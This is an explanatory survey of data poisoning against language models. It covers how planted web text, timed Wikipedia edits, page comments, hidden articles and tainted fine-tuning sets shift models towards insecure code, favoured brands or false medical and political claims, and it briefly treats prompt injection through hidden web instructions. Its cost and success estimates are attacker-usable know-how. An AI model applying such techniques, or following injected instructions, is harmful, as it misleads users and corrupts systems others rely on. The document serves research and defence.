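# Triggerless data poisoning: how training data shifts what a language model does by default

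## What a model's defaults are and how poisoning can change them

Triggerless data poisoning means manipulating a language model's training data so that its ordinary answers change for every user, with no secret phrase needed to activate the change. It affects choices that a request leaves open, such as which software library to import, which brand to praise, or which version of a disputed fact to state. Nearly every reply involves such choices, and training largely determines how the model makes them.

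The request "write a script that encrypts this file" doesn't specify an encryption library, a cipher or a mode, which is the procedure for applying the cipher to data longer than one block. The script also needs a nonce (a value that must not repeat under the same key), a way to turn a password into a key, somewhere to keep that key, and ideally an authentication check that exposes tampering. The model's script determines these details, and many users will never look at them.

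Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, measured how models fill gaps of this kind. They gave seven models 150 cryptographic programming tasks, each in three wordings, and had GPT-4o search the Python code for flaws. When the prompt asked for production-ready code and offered no security guidance, 74.2% of the outputs contained at least one flaw. When it spelled out good practice, the figure fell only to 71.7%. These rates are approximate, because GPT-4o's verdicts were about 86% accurate against a human audit of 210 outputs. The experiment involved no poisoning, so it shows the defaults that a poisoner would start from.

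### Defaults as probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), drawing one token from that distribution, and repeating. When a request x leaves a choice open, each possible answer a therefore has a probability too, written p(a | x), which is the share of the model's outputs that contain a when x is repeated many times. The model's default for that choice is the whole distribution over possible answers. Where one answer dominates, "the default" can also mean that answer.

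Models follow some defaults almost every time and others less consistently. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define underspecification as omitting essential requirements from a prompt, leaving several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and measured how often models met a requirement that the prompt did not state. In 41.1% of cases, models met the requirement in more than 98% of outputs. This share was 70.7% for formatting requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as a warning about the weather.

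Repeating a request often doesn't reveal that it allowed more than one answer. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, made the descriptions of short Python exercises vague and drew ten programs per exercise from each of three coding models. On 50.3% to 73.0% of the exercises, depending on the model and the kind of vagueness, all ten programs behaved identically on the test inputs. With 25 programs per exercise, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%, so in some cases the models could give other answers but rarely did. One unaltered exercise was to find the maximum of a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number, but the exercise's tests required the largest integer.

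Poisoning changes p(a | x), the probability that a model gives answer a to prompt x. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes the attacker's aim as raising the probability of a chosen completion, such as the weak encryption mode ECB, in a chosen code context. The attack can do this without changing the most probable answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writing encryption scripts uses the sound mode GCM 80% of the time, the older CBC 15% and ECB 5%. If poisoning lowers GCM's share to 45% and raises ECB's to 40%, with CBC unchanged, GCM is still the most common answer, and someone who tries the request once or twice may well see nothing odd.

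### How data reaches the model

Developers train a language model in stages, and different people can contribute data to each.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, mostly from the web. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, to raise the probability of each token that came next in the text. When the text resolves the same choice in different ways, training error is smallest if the model's probabilities match how often each option appears. If 50 of 1,000 training scripts that pick an encryption mode pick ECB, adding 100 more ECB scripts raises ECB's share from 5% to 13.6%. The 950 scripts that pick another mode are competing clean evidence, meaning unpoisoned examples that favour a different option. Real models generalise from related text rather than counting examples, and later training stages can override what pretraining taught, so this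 arithmetic is a better guide to the direction of a shift than to its size.

Anyone who publishes text where a crawler collects it can contribute to pretraining data. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content before a developer downloads it.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from instructions paired with good responses. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often take these pairs from public repositories such as Hugging Face or from outside vendors. Anyone who supplies such a dataset can add poisoned pairs to it. In preference training, each record contains a query, two responses, and a label showing which response is better. The developer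 may fit a reward model that scores responses and then train the language model to score well, or may directly raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The labels come from human annotators or from other companies' models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) argues that the owner of the model being trained therefore usually cannot trace how each record was produced.

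Data poisoning means adding or altering training data at any of these stages so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. A data poisoner has less power because the victim runs the training, and the attacker can't be sure that the effect of the planted examples will survive it.

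### From a secret phrase to every request

A trigger is an input pattern that the attacker chooses to switch on a planted behaviour. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. NIST adds in its glossary that the trigger must be rare in normal use, because otherwise users would encounter the behaviour and become suspicious. Early attacks on language models used rare, meaningless strings such as "cf" as triggers.

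Later experiments moved towards conditions that users meet by chance. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 poisoned models whose conditions include the single token "pls", a phrase stating the year, and a request written in Gen-Z slang. Fu and colleagues used the everyday sentence "What do you think?" at the end of a query. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) describes an attack on code completion triggered by a standard licence line that appears in 0.13% of the training files, so every programmer who works on such a file supplies the trigger without knowing it.

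Further along, the condition is what the request is about rather than a pattern added to it. It may be a coding situation, such as a programmer selecting an encryption mode. It may be a task. The models that Sun and colleagues poisoned insert a chosen name or place whenever a user asks for a poem, for example. It may also be a topic. In one set of the *ToxScreen* models, the planted behaviour is hostility towards a famous person whenever that person comes up. At the far end, the change affects every request, for instance by giving all replies a new tone.

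Poisoning is triggerless when its only condition is the affected subject or task itself, so that everyone who faces the choice meets the condition. For example, every encryption script needs a mode, so poisoning that makes the model more likely to choose ECB affects everyone who asks for such a script. An attack that depends on a licence line plants a backdoor, however common the line is, because the line has no bearing on whether the code is secure. Schuster and colleagues ran both kinds of attack. Their untargeted attack changed suggestions for all files, while their targeted attack changed them only in files with features typical of one repository or developer.

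Researchers use the word "trigger" inconsistently. Schuster and colleagues use it for any code context where they want the insecure suggestion to appear. In *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), another attack on code-suggestion models, the "trigger" in the main example is any function in a web application built with the Flask framework that answers a user by rendering a page template. Such functions are ordinary, and the attack plants an insecure way of writing them. Two benchmarks from 2026 use opposite words for similar arrangements. Hughes and colleagues call the famous person a "context-dependent trigger", while Sun and colleagues call their task-level attack trigger-free. Fendley and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers, use the term "identity trigger" when the attacker leaves the input unchanged. By the test above, all of these except the targeted code attack are triggerless when the attacker adds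 nothing to the user's request.

The two kinds of attack also need different training data. To tie a behaviour to a trigger, Hughes and colleagues included the same instructions without the trigger, paired with normal answers, so that the model would not learn the behaviour in general. A triggerless attacker does not need such pairs within the affected subject, because the aim is to change the model's answers throughout that subject. Examples from outside the subject can still help to confine the change. The training set for the hostile-topic models paired prompts about other matters with neutral answers.

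### Measuring success and spillover

Sun and colleagues give a formal statement of the attacker's problem. The victim trains on

D_train = D_clean ∪ D_poison,

where the poisoned set contains far fewer examples than the clean one. Requests fall into two groups that do not overlap: target requests, on which the attacker wants the planted behaviour, and all others. Let S(x) equal 1 if the model's output on request x shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The attacker wants

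- attack success rate = average of S(x) over target requests → 1
- spillover = average of S(x) over other requests → 0

and also wants the model to do its ordinary work about as well as one trained on clean data alone, since a drop in quality would invite inspection.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to import a little-known encryption library. A tester sends the poisoned model 200 requests for encryption scripts, and 150 of the outputs import the library, so the attack success rate is 75%. The tester then sends 500 requests unrelated to encryption, and the library appears in two outputs, a spillover of 0.4%. Even if it had appeared in none of them, the true spillover rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence.

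The 75% should be compared with the rate for a model trained in the same way on clean data. If that model imports the library in 10 of the 200 scripts, or 5%, poisoning accounts for 70 percentage points. Fu and colleagues build this subtraction into their measure of success. It matters more without a trigger than with one, because a clean model would not be expected to respond to a trigger such as "cf" but may well already produce the behaviour the poisoner wants. If the planted behaviour were "code with at least one cryptographic flaw", for example, a success rate of 78% would be hard to distinguish from the 74.2% that Manolov and colleagues found without any attack.

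Poison can be reported as a count or as a rate, and the choice affects how large an attack looks. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, such as the often-quoted 250 documents for planting a backdoor. The poison rate is their share of all training examples or of all training tokens. In a typical run, Sun and colleagues added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, so about 1% of the examples were poisoned. Because the poisoned examples were longer than average, they made up 1.8% of the tokens.

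In the formal statement, the clean examples come only from non-target tasks, so the fine-tuning set has no clean examples of the target task to counteract the poisoned ones. Someone who plants claims about a well-known brand in web text, however, has to outweigh everything else on the web about that brand. A success rate from one setting is therefore a poor guide to the other.

### Intent, accident and run-time manipulation

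In an attack in the strict sense, an adversary wants the model to fail its users, for example by writing code that the adversary can later exploit. Companies or states that deliberately seed training data use the same channel with other motives. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) notes that firms have a financial interest in chatbots that recommend their products, and that propagandists may hope to move public opinion. The paper contrasts such "belief manipulation", which affects any user who asks about the targeted comparison, with attacks that require knowledge of a trigger. Marketing is hard to distinguish from poisoning, because a company that fills the web with praise of its own product may be thinking of search engines and human readers as much as of language models.

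A model's defaults can shift by accident just as they would under attack, for example when a developer collects an unrepresentative sample of the web or unintentionally rewards a habit. Yang and colleagues found that between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, the model became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmable output when the prompt did not ask for it. An outsider who compares two such versions cannot tell whether new data, a new training method or poison caused the change. The weights also contain no record of motives such as the commercial and political ones described in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. A model audit, which searches for unwanted behaviour after training, can at best establish that a default has shifted. Finding out why requires evidence from outside the model, such as records of where the training data came from.

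Unlike training-data poisoning, manipulation at run time leaves the model's weights unchanged. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the fact that a model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single input. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to recommend some product, and an assistant that reads the page while answering may follow it. Attackers can also tamper with search results without adding instructions. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents and places them in the model's input before it answers, so a false document can cause an uncompromised model to give a false answer. NIST calls this "knowledge base poisoning", although it involves no training.

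An injected instruction or a false search result stops working once the text is no longer in the input. A shift in the weights lasts until further training removes it, and it is present in every product that uses the model, including those with no web access. Asking the same question with search switched off and no outside documents in the input helps to tell the two apart. A single web page can cause both, because an assistant may retrieve it today and a crawler may collect it for the next model's pretraining.

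## Brand and factual preferences planted in web text

A company that wants language models to prefer its printers can start by publishing text that praises them, and anyone who wants models to repeat a falsehood can start by publishing text that asserts it. The text changes a model's defaults only if it gets into the pretraining corpus, shifts the model's probabilities during pretraining, and still has some effect after the developer turns the model into an assistant. Researchers have measured all of these steps, though mostly in separate experiments, and planted text loses much of its effect over the course of them.

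### Edits to Wikipedia

Early work on how poisoned text enters training data looked at sources that developers were known to use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied Wikipedia as it worked in 2022. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which at that time came out twice a month for the English edition. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied, so everyone who trains on that snapshot also trains on any vandalism it captured.

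The copying took nearly a day. It went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could use one snapshot to predict when the next would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. A malicious edit fails if it is made after an article is copied, or so early that an editor undoes it before then. The researchers went through 18 months of edit histories to estimate the risk of editing too early, and found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They calculated that an attacker who made one well-timed attempt on every article could have gotten malicious text into the snapshot for at least 6.5% of them. For 35 other language editions, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one.

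The researchers calculated these figures without editing any articles. They expected limits on editing speed and bans on offending IP addresses to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%, although an attacker targeting only a few articles could try each one repeatedly. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that it could include trusted moderators' corrections. They estimated that editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

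The potential effect of such an attack depends on how much of the corpus is Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* puts Wikipedia at 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which would let an attacker poison up to 0.27% of that data. In Dolma 3, a newer corpus from the same institute, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents, so poisoning 6.5% of those would affect about 0.004% of the corpus's documents. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a share of documents is not a share of text, but web pages from other sites now make up nearly all the documents in such a corpus.

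Carlini and colleagues also calculated the cost of the domain purchases that NIST describes, using domains whose registration had expired. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets of web addresses and captions. The team looked for signs that someone had already done this to two such datasets and found none. Buying domains is less effective against a text corpus whose maintainers distribute the text itself, because the new owner can then influence only later crawls.

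### Comments on ordinary websites

Many websites let strangers add text to their pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left on such a page would end up in a training corpus. Their method, which they call HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(inclusion) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

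To estimate the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3. They detected comments on 3.4% of the pages.

A crawler stores a page's code, and corpus builders then run a tool that strips out menus, scripts and other clutter. Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in stored pages with planted questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words, then ran the extraction tool that Dolma 3's developers used. The tool kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

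Next came Dolma 3's filters. Rules about matters such as length, repetition and blocked addresses passed 28.8% of the pages. A check for English passed 40.4% of those that remained, and a classifier that scores the quality of a document passed 47.1% of the rest. Together the filters let through 5.5%. A further step that removes duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because the same comment on two different pages does not make the pages duplicates. The full estimate is therefore

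0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

This is the chance for a web page drawn at random. The first step reduces it the most, because most pages have no comments. Someone who posts only on pages with comments has a higher chance, about 4% per comment (0.719 × 0.055).

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. To reach that level, however, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that allows comments. The attacker's share of the text would also be far smaller than their share of the documents. If all pages were the same length and each comment made up 5% of its page, comments on 0.13% of pages would make up about 0.0065% of the words.

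The first factor is probably too high because it counts every page where the researchers detected comments, whether or not a stranger could post one. In a separate breakdown of 372,883 pages with comment features, about 23% (84,429) had forms that anyone could use without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and they survived the later steps at the same rate, the estimate would drop to roughly 0.03%. An attacker could open accounts on some of the other sites, but spam filters and moderators would remove some comments before a crawler arrived. For ethical reasons, the researchers tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments. They also tested only one set of filters, and companies that build commercial models may use stricter ones.

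The filters did little to single out planted text. Of the pages with planted comments, 5.5% survived filtering, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. They also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not significantly improve. Both results make sense if a page's survival depends mostly on its main content, since the wording of a comment would then make little difference.

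### Why adverts stay out

A company can also openly buy adverts to put its own words on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues found that adverts sold through automated exchanges do not reach training text, because the visitor's browser fetches them after loading the page, whereas Common Crawl stores the page as the server first sends it. Of 1,056,481 advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none held a text advert.

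Some crawlers do load pages fully, as a browser would, so the researchers repeated the test that way on 10,000 pages. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held the advert in a frame whose contents the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but all of it was either stray code or links that Google generates when no advert fills a slot.

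The researchers left out sponsored articles and affiliate links, which publishers place on their own pages. A crawler collects a sponsored article like any other, so the finding about adverts is no reason to think such paid praise stays out of training data.

### Text that activists serve to crawlers

Some website owners deliberately feed bad text to AI companies' crawlers. In January 2026 Futurism reported the launch of Poison Fountain, a project that describes machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and is meant to damage models by getting crawlers to collect harmful training data. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which compares several such tools, Poison Fountain generates new text for each request. The text resembles technical documentation and source code but contains semantic errors.

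Other activists help distribute this material. Miasma is a small server program that sends scrapers Poison Fountain's text, along with links that lead them to more of it. Its documentation describes it as a way to fight back against companies that take websites' contents for training. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software, puts links to poisoned pages on every forum page and hides them from human visitors. By default, it also lists the poisoned pages in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages not to visit, so crawlers that obey the file never collect them.

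Some people serve garbage to crawlers without wanting to change a model. According to its documentation, iocaine, another tool for website owners, is meant to reduce the load that crawlers put on servers. According to an Open Source Security (2026) interview about the tool, its garbage pages exist to trap bots in an endless maze of links. *Anti-AI in the Wild* classes iocaine and a similar tool, Nepenthes, as attempts to use up crawlers' resources, and only Poison Fountain as data poisoning.

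Outsiders can't easily tell whether any of this text has reached a commercial model, because the companies that run the crawlers don't publish what they fetch or keep. Random strings of words are an obvious target for quality filters. Code with subtle mistakes is harder to filter out because people also write flawed code, and enough of it might affect how a model programs. But these tools are not designed to make a model prefer a particular brand or assert a particular fact.

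Activists have also tried to plant specific falsehoods, and the results are easy to mistake for training effects. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results included the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes this partly to the search tool's own errors and partly to a Reddit group that makes up stories for AI systems to absorb. The group had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and found chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later.

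No developer pretrains and releases a new model in a day, so the chatbots must have found the ranking by searching the web. The rabies story likewise appeared in a tool that summarises search results. Both are cases of run-time manipulation, not evidence that anyone changed a model's weights.

### What models learn from planted comparisons

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* describes an experiment that put planted comparisons directly into a training corpus, without addressing how they would get there. The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison.

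The planted text covered 50 product comparisons, such as HP against Epson printers, and 50 factual ones, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. The researchers picked the favoured product at random, but for facts they always favoured the false answer. The factual comparisons are a harder test in one respect, because ordinary web text contains plenty of clean evidence about Everest's height that contradicts the planted claim.

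GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each comparison and two answers to each question, one favouring each side. The researchers put 40 of the questions into the training data as short dialogues between a user and an assistant, using the answer that favoured the planted side, and kept the other 10 for testing. The test therefore used new questions about comparisons covered in training, so it did not measure whether praise for HP's printers would also make a model more likely to favour HP's laptops.

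After pretraining, the researchers turned the models into assistants using clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that needs no reward model. They counted the attack as successful on a test question if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite answer. They then compared the success rate with that of clean models trained the same way.

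Poisoned models leaned towards the planted side on both products and facts, and still did so after both stages of post-training. The paper's charts show increases of between zero and 25 percentage points over clean models. When asked after post-training whether Texas is larger than California, one 7-billion-parameter model replied that Texas is slightly smaller and gave false areas to match. This shows that a planted belief can surface in a written answer, but the researchers picked the reply as an illustration, so it is little evidence of how often that happens.

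The same paper's often-cited finding that 0.001% of the data is enough comes from a different attack, in which a trigger makes the model produce gibberish. Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers tested lower poison rates only for this attack, their most potent. They ran the belief experiment only at 0.1%. The well-known result that 250 documents can plant a backdoor also concerns triggered behaviour, so neither number is an estimate of how little text would shift a brand preference.

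### What survives post-training

Graf and colleagues also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on planted comparisons, using three of the same product pairs and varying the poison rate. They trained each poisoned model on text favouring one side of a single pair: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They wrote 60 questions and answers for each pair, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data.

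The score is how often a model prefers an answer naming the planted favourite to the same answer with the two names swapped. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%, so they had little preference. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs. "Base" means after pretraining and "tuned" means after fine-tuning. The percentages are the share of tokens that were poisoned.

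| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Poisoning at the 0.1% rate raised the largest base model's preference from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean data, 2.6 points of that 19.0-point increase remained. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%, while the 709-million-parameter model kept only 4%.

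The poison rate affected the shift in base models, especially small ones. At a rate of 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The amount of poisoned data may explain this growth, without larger models being more susceptible. The researchers trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poison rate the largest model's training data contained 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest's.

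After fine-tuning, the largest model's shift was between 2.3 and 3.3 points at all three poisoning rates, although the highest rate was a hundred times the lowest. Differences this small are hard to interpret with only 20 test questions per pair. All 15 tuned figures in the table are positive, which suggests that a small effect of the poisoning remained after fine-tuning, but models of the same size share a clean baseline, so their results aren't independent.

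The layout of the planted text also affected how much of the shift survived fine-tuning. The table covers text with "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a filter could easily catch. Graf and colleagues also tried plain question-and-answer labels and text with no labels, which looks most like a normal comment. At the 0.1% rate, the largest base model shifted by 18 to 19 points with each layout. After fine-tuning, 2.2 points of the shift remained with question-and-answer labels, while the model trained on unlabelled text ended 0.3 points below the clean model.

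Some of the apparent loss may come from a change in test format. The researchers tested base models in the same layout as the poison and fine-tuned models in the chat format used for fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model might still hold a preference but express it less readily. The format change can't explain all of the loss, because the smallest fine-tuned model kept more of its shift from unlabelled text (9.0 points) than from dialogues (7.4).

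### Why the two experiments point different ways

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reports that planted beliefs persist and finds no clear relation between persistence and model size. Graf and colleagues found that planted beliefs persisted little, and less in larger models than in smaller ones. The two papers' experiments differ enough that both could be right.

The amount of poison does not explain the gap. The earlier experiment spread its poison, 0.1% of the training tokens, over 100 comparisons, so each received about 0.001% if the split was equal. Graf and colleagues used all of each model's poison on one pair. Even at their lowest poisoning rate, that pair had about as large a share of the training tokens as each comparison in the earlier experiment.

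Post-training is a more likely cause, since the two teams used different datasets and procedures, and chat data can overwrite a preference without mentioning either brand. The earlier models went through an extra stage of preference training, so the number of stages alone can't explain the difference. Testing whether post-training is the cause would require varying the post-training data while holding the pretrained model fixed, which neither team did.

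The effect of model size is hard to compare across the two experiments because they set the amount of training data differently. The earlier experiment gave every model 100 billion tokens, or about 166 per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest, so its large models were lightly trained for their size. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio constant. The largest model in either experiment had 7 billion parameters, and commercial assistants go through far longer post-training. The decline with size in the later experiment suggests that brand preferences planted in pretraining would be weak in such assistants, but extrapolating from models this small is a guess.

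Both experiments also repeated a small amount of text many times. Forty short answers of about 50 tokens each total about 2,000 tokens, and 0.1% of the largest model's training data in the later experiment is about 52 million tokens, so each answer must have appeared roughly 26,000 times. A real campaign would probably use more varied wording, which might teach a preference more broadly or less firmly, but neither experiment tested this.

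Both teams compared the probabilities of two prepared answers. This takes less effort than reading what models write and is more sensitive, but it does not give the attack success rate, which counts actual outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clean model recommends Renault in 4% of its replies and Citroen in 3%, and otherwise replies that the choice depends on the buyer's needs. If poisoning raises Citroen's share to 5% and leaves Renault's at 4%, the model's preference has flipped by this measure, but 91% of its replies are still neutral.

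The measure can also understate an effect. If a clean model already leaned slightly towards Citroen, poisoning could raise the share of replies recommending the brand from 5% to 50% without changing the score on that question. So neither the 19.0-point increase nor the remaining 2.6 points measures how many more users would read a recommendation for the planted brand.

### Keeping planted claims out

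Graf and colleagues suggest several data-level defences but did not test them. A corpus builder could have the extraction tool recognise comments and either drop them or filter them separately from the main text. This would address the main weakness that HALFLIFE exposed, since current filters are applied to whole documents. The drawback would be greatest on forums and question-and-answer sites, where users' posts are the main reason to collect the page.

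Builders could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Or they could compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Most new comments are harmless, so these would still need closer inspection to determine whether they are poison. Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast visitors post, and removing repetitive comments. Most of the affected sites run on WordPress, so a change to WordPress would reach them.

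Carlini and colleagues describe a possible defense for images and captions, which is to trust only what many separate websites agree on. This would stop someone who controls a few pages, but it would be less effective against a promotional campaign, whose purpose is to put the same claim on as many sites as possible.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them, which can also remove some planted text. Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. Rewriting almost eliminated the artificial kinds. Random characters remained in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger for an attack on safety training in 6.7%. Claims that one brand is better than another remained in 65.3%, because a faithful paraphrase of a page keeps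 its opinions.

Rewriting kept the question-and-answer layout in only 34.3% of those documents, so it often turned a planted exchange into ordinary prose. The unlabelled text in the training experiment was also closer to ordinary prose, and its effect disappeared in the largest model after fine-tuning. Rewriting might therefore weaken some of the claims it preserves, but the researchers did not test this by training a model on the rewritten pages.

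## False medical facts and state propaganda

A model that repeats falsehoods by default can harm people who ask ordinary questions about vaccines or wars. Medical researchers have planted such falsehoods in a training corpus and measured the result. Political falsehoods were on the web long before anyone studied their effect on language models, so most researchers start with a chatbot's answer and have to work out whether the claim came from the model's weights or a live search.

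### Vaccine misinformation in the Pile

In January 2025 Daniel Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a simulated attack against the Pile, a public training dataset that includes medical collections such as PubMed. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers used AI to generate 150,000 medical articles in 24 hours. In one test, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. Tian and Rizoiu note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) that the study assessed harm through blinded clinical review and used unpoisoned models as a baseline.

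TechSpot reported that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same poison rate, but that share includes mistakes a clean model would also make.

The false articles make up only 0.001% of the training data, but they compete mainly with other text about vaccines. If, hypothetically, such text made up 0.02% of a corpus, the poison would be about 5% of what the model read on the subject. TechSpot also quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing under $100. The estimate is based on the same 0.001% poison rate and the assumption that a much larger model would be about as susceptible.

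The researchers put their articles directly into the dataset. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where they work, they also showed how invisible code on a web page could hide a fake article for crawlers to collect. One example was a fabricated study claiming that surgeons can safely open the skull without anaesthesia. Like planted comments, hidden text would reach the training data only if extraction and filtering didn't remove it.

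The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, probably because such tests cover medicine broadly and contain few questions about any one planted claim. According to Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025), neither later training nor retrieval of documents fixed the problem. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the brand preferences largely faded after fine-tuning. The two studies used different data, training and measures, so they don't show that medical falsehoods are inherently harder to remove than brand preferences. The physician Babatunde Carew considers the medical study's use of only one training dataset a significant limitation.

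### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also built a check that examines a model's answers instead of its training data. A biomedical knowledge graph records established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. The check compares the medical claims in an answer with these relationships and flags claims that the graph does not support. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, it had a recall of 91.9%, meaning that it caught that share of the harmful content, and an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines recall R with precision P, the share of flagged content that really is harmful:

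F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With these values, P is about 80%, so roughly one warning in five was a false alarm.

A larger share of the check's warnings would be false in use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. If half of the test passages were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if a deployed model gave 70 harmful answers in every 1,000, the check would catch about 64 of them but also flag about 210 harmless answers, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. A hospital could still use it to decide which answers a clinician should read.

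The check uses only the model's output, so it also applies to errors from retrieved documents. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for medical tools already in use, hostile instructions in retrieved text are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

### What direct questions miss

Tian and Rizoiu found that even when a tester knows which falsehood to look for, asking the model about it can mislead in both directions. They continued training eight models on text containing 1,000 false statements per country, for example that the capital of France is Berlin. Control models received the same text with the true capitals. When asked directly, the poisoned models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

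The researchers then used the models' answers to make a decision. A model answered yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four of eight city cards, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick a card. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models. Other mistakes also increased. With Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while choices of the false capital rose by 10.3.

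A correct answer to a direct question can be just as uninformative. In one experiment, researchers replaced true statements with false ones and later trained the model on the true statements. The model then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the rule picked the right card on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below chance. With clean models given the same correction, the rule was right on 88.4% of boards. The result comes from three runs of one model. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them.

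The same paper tested real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts had claimed that police arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained models on the posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text, then asked them for summaries and briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers presented arson arrests as fact, compared with 3 after training on the corrected versions and 1 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 included the number 183, so an audit that searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

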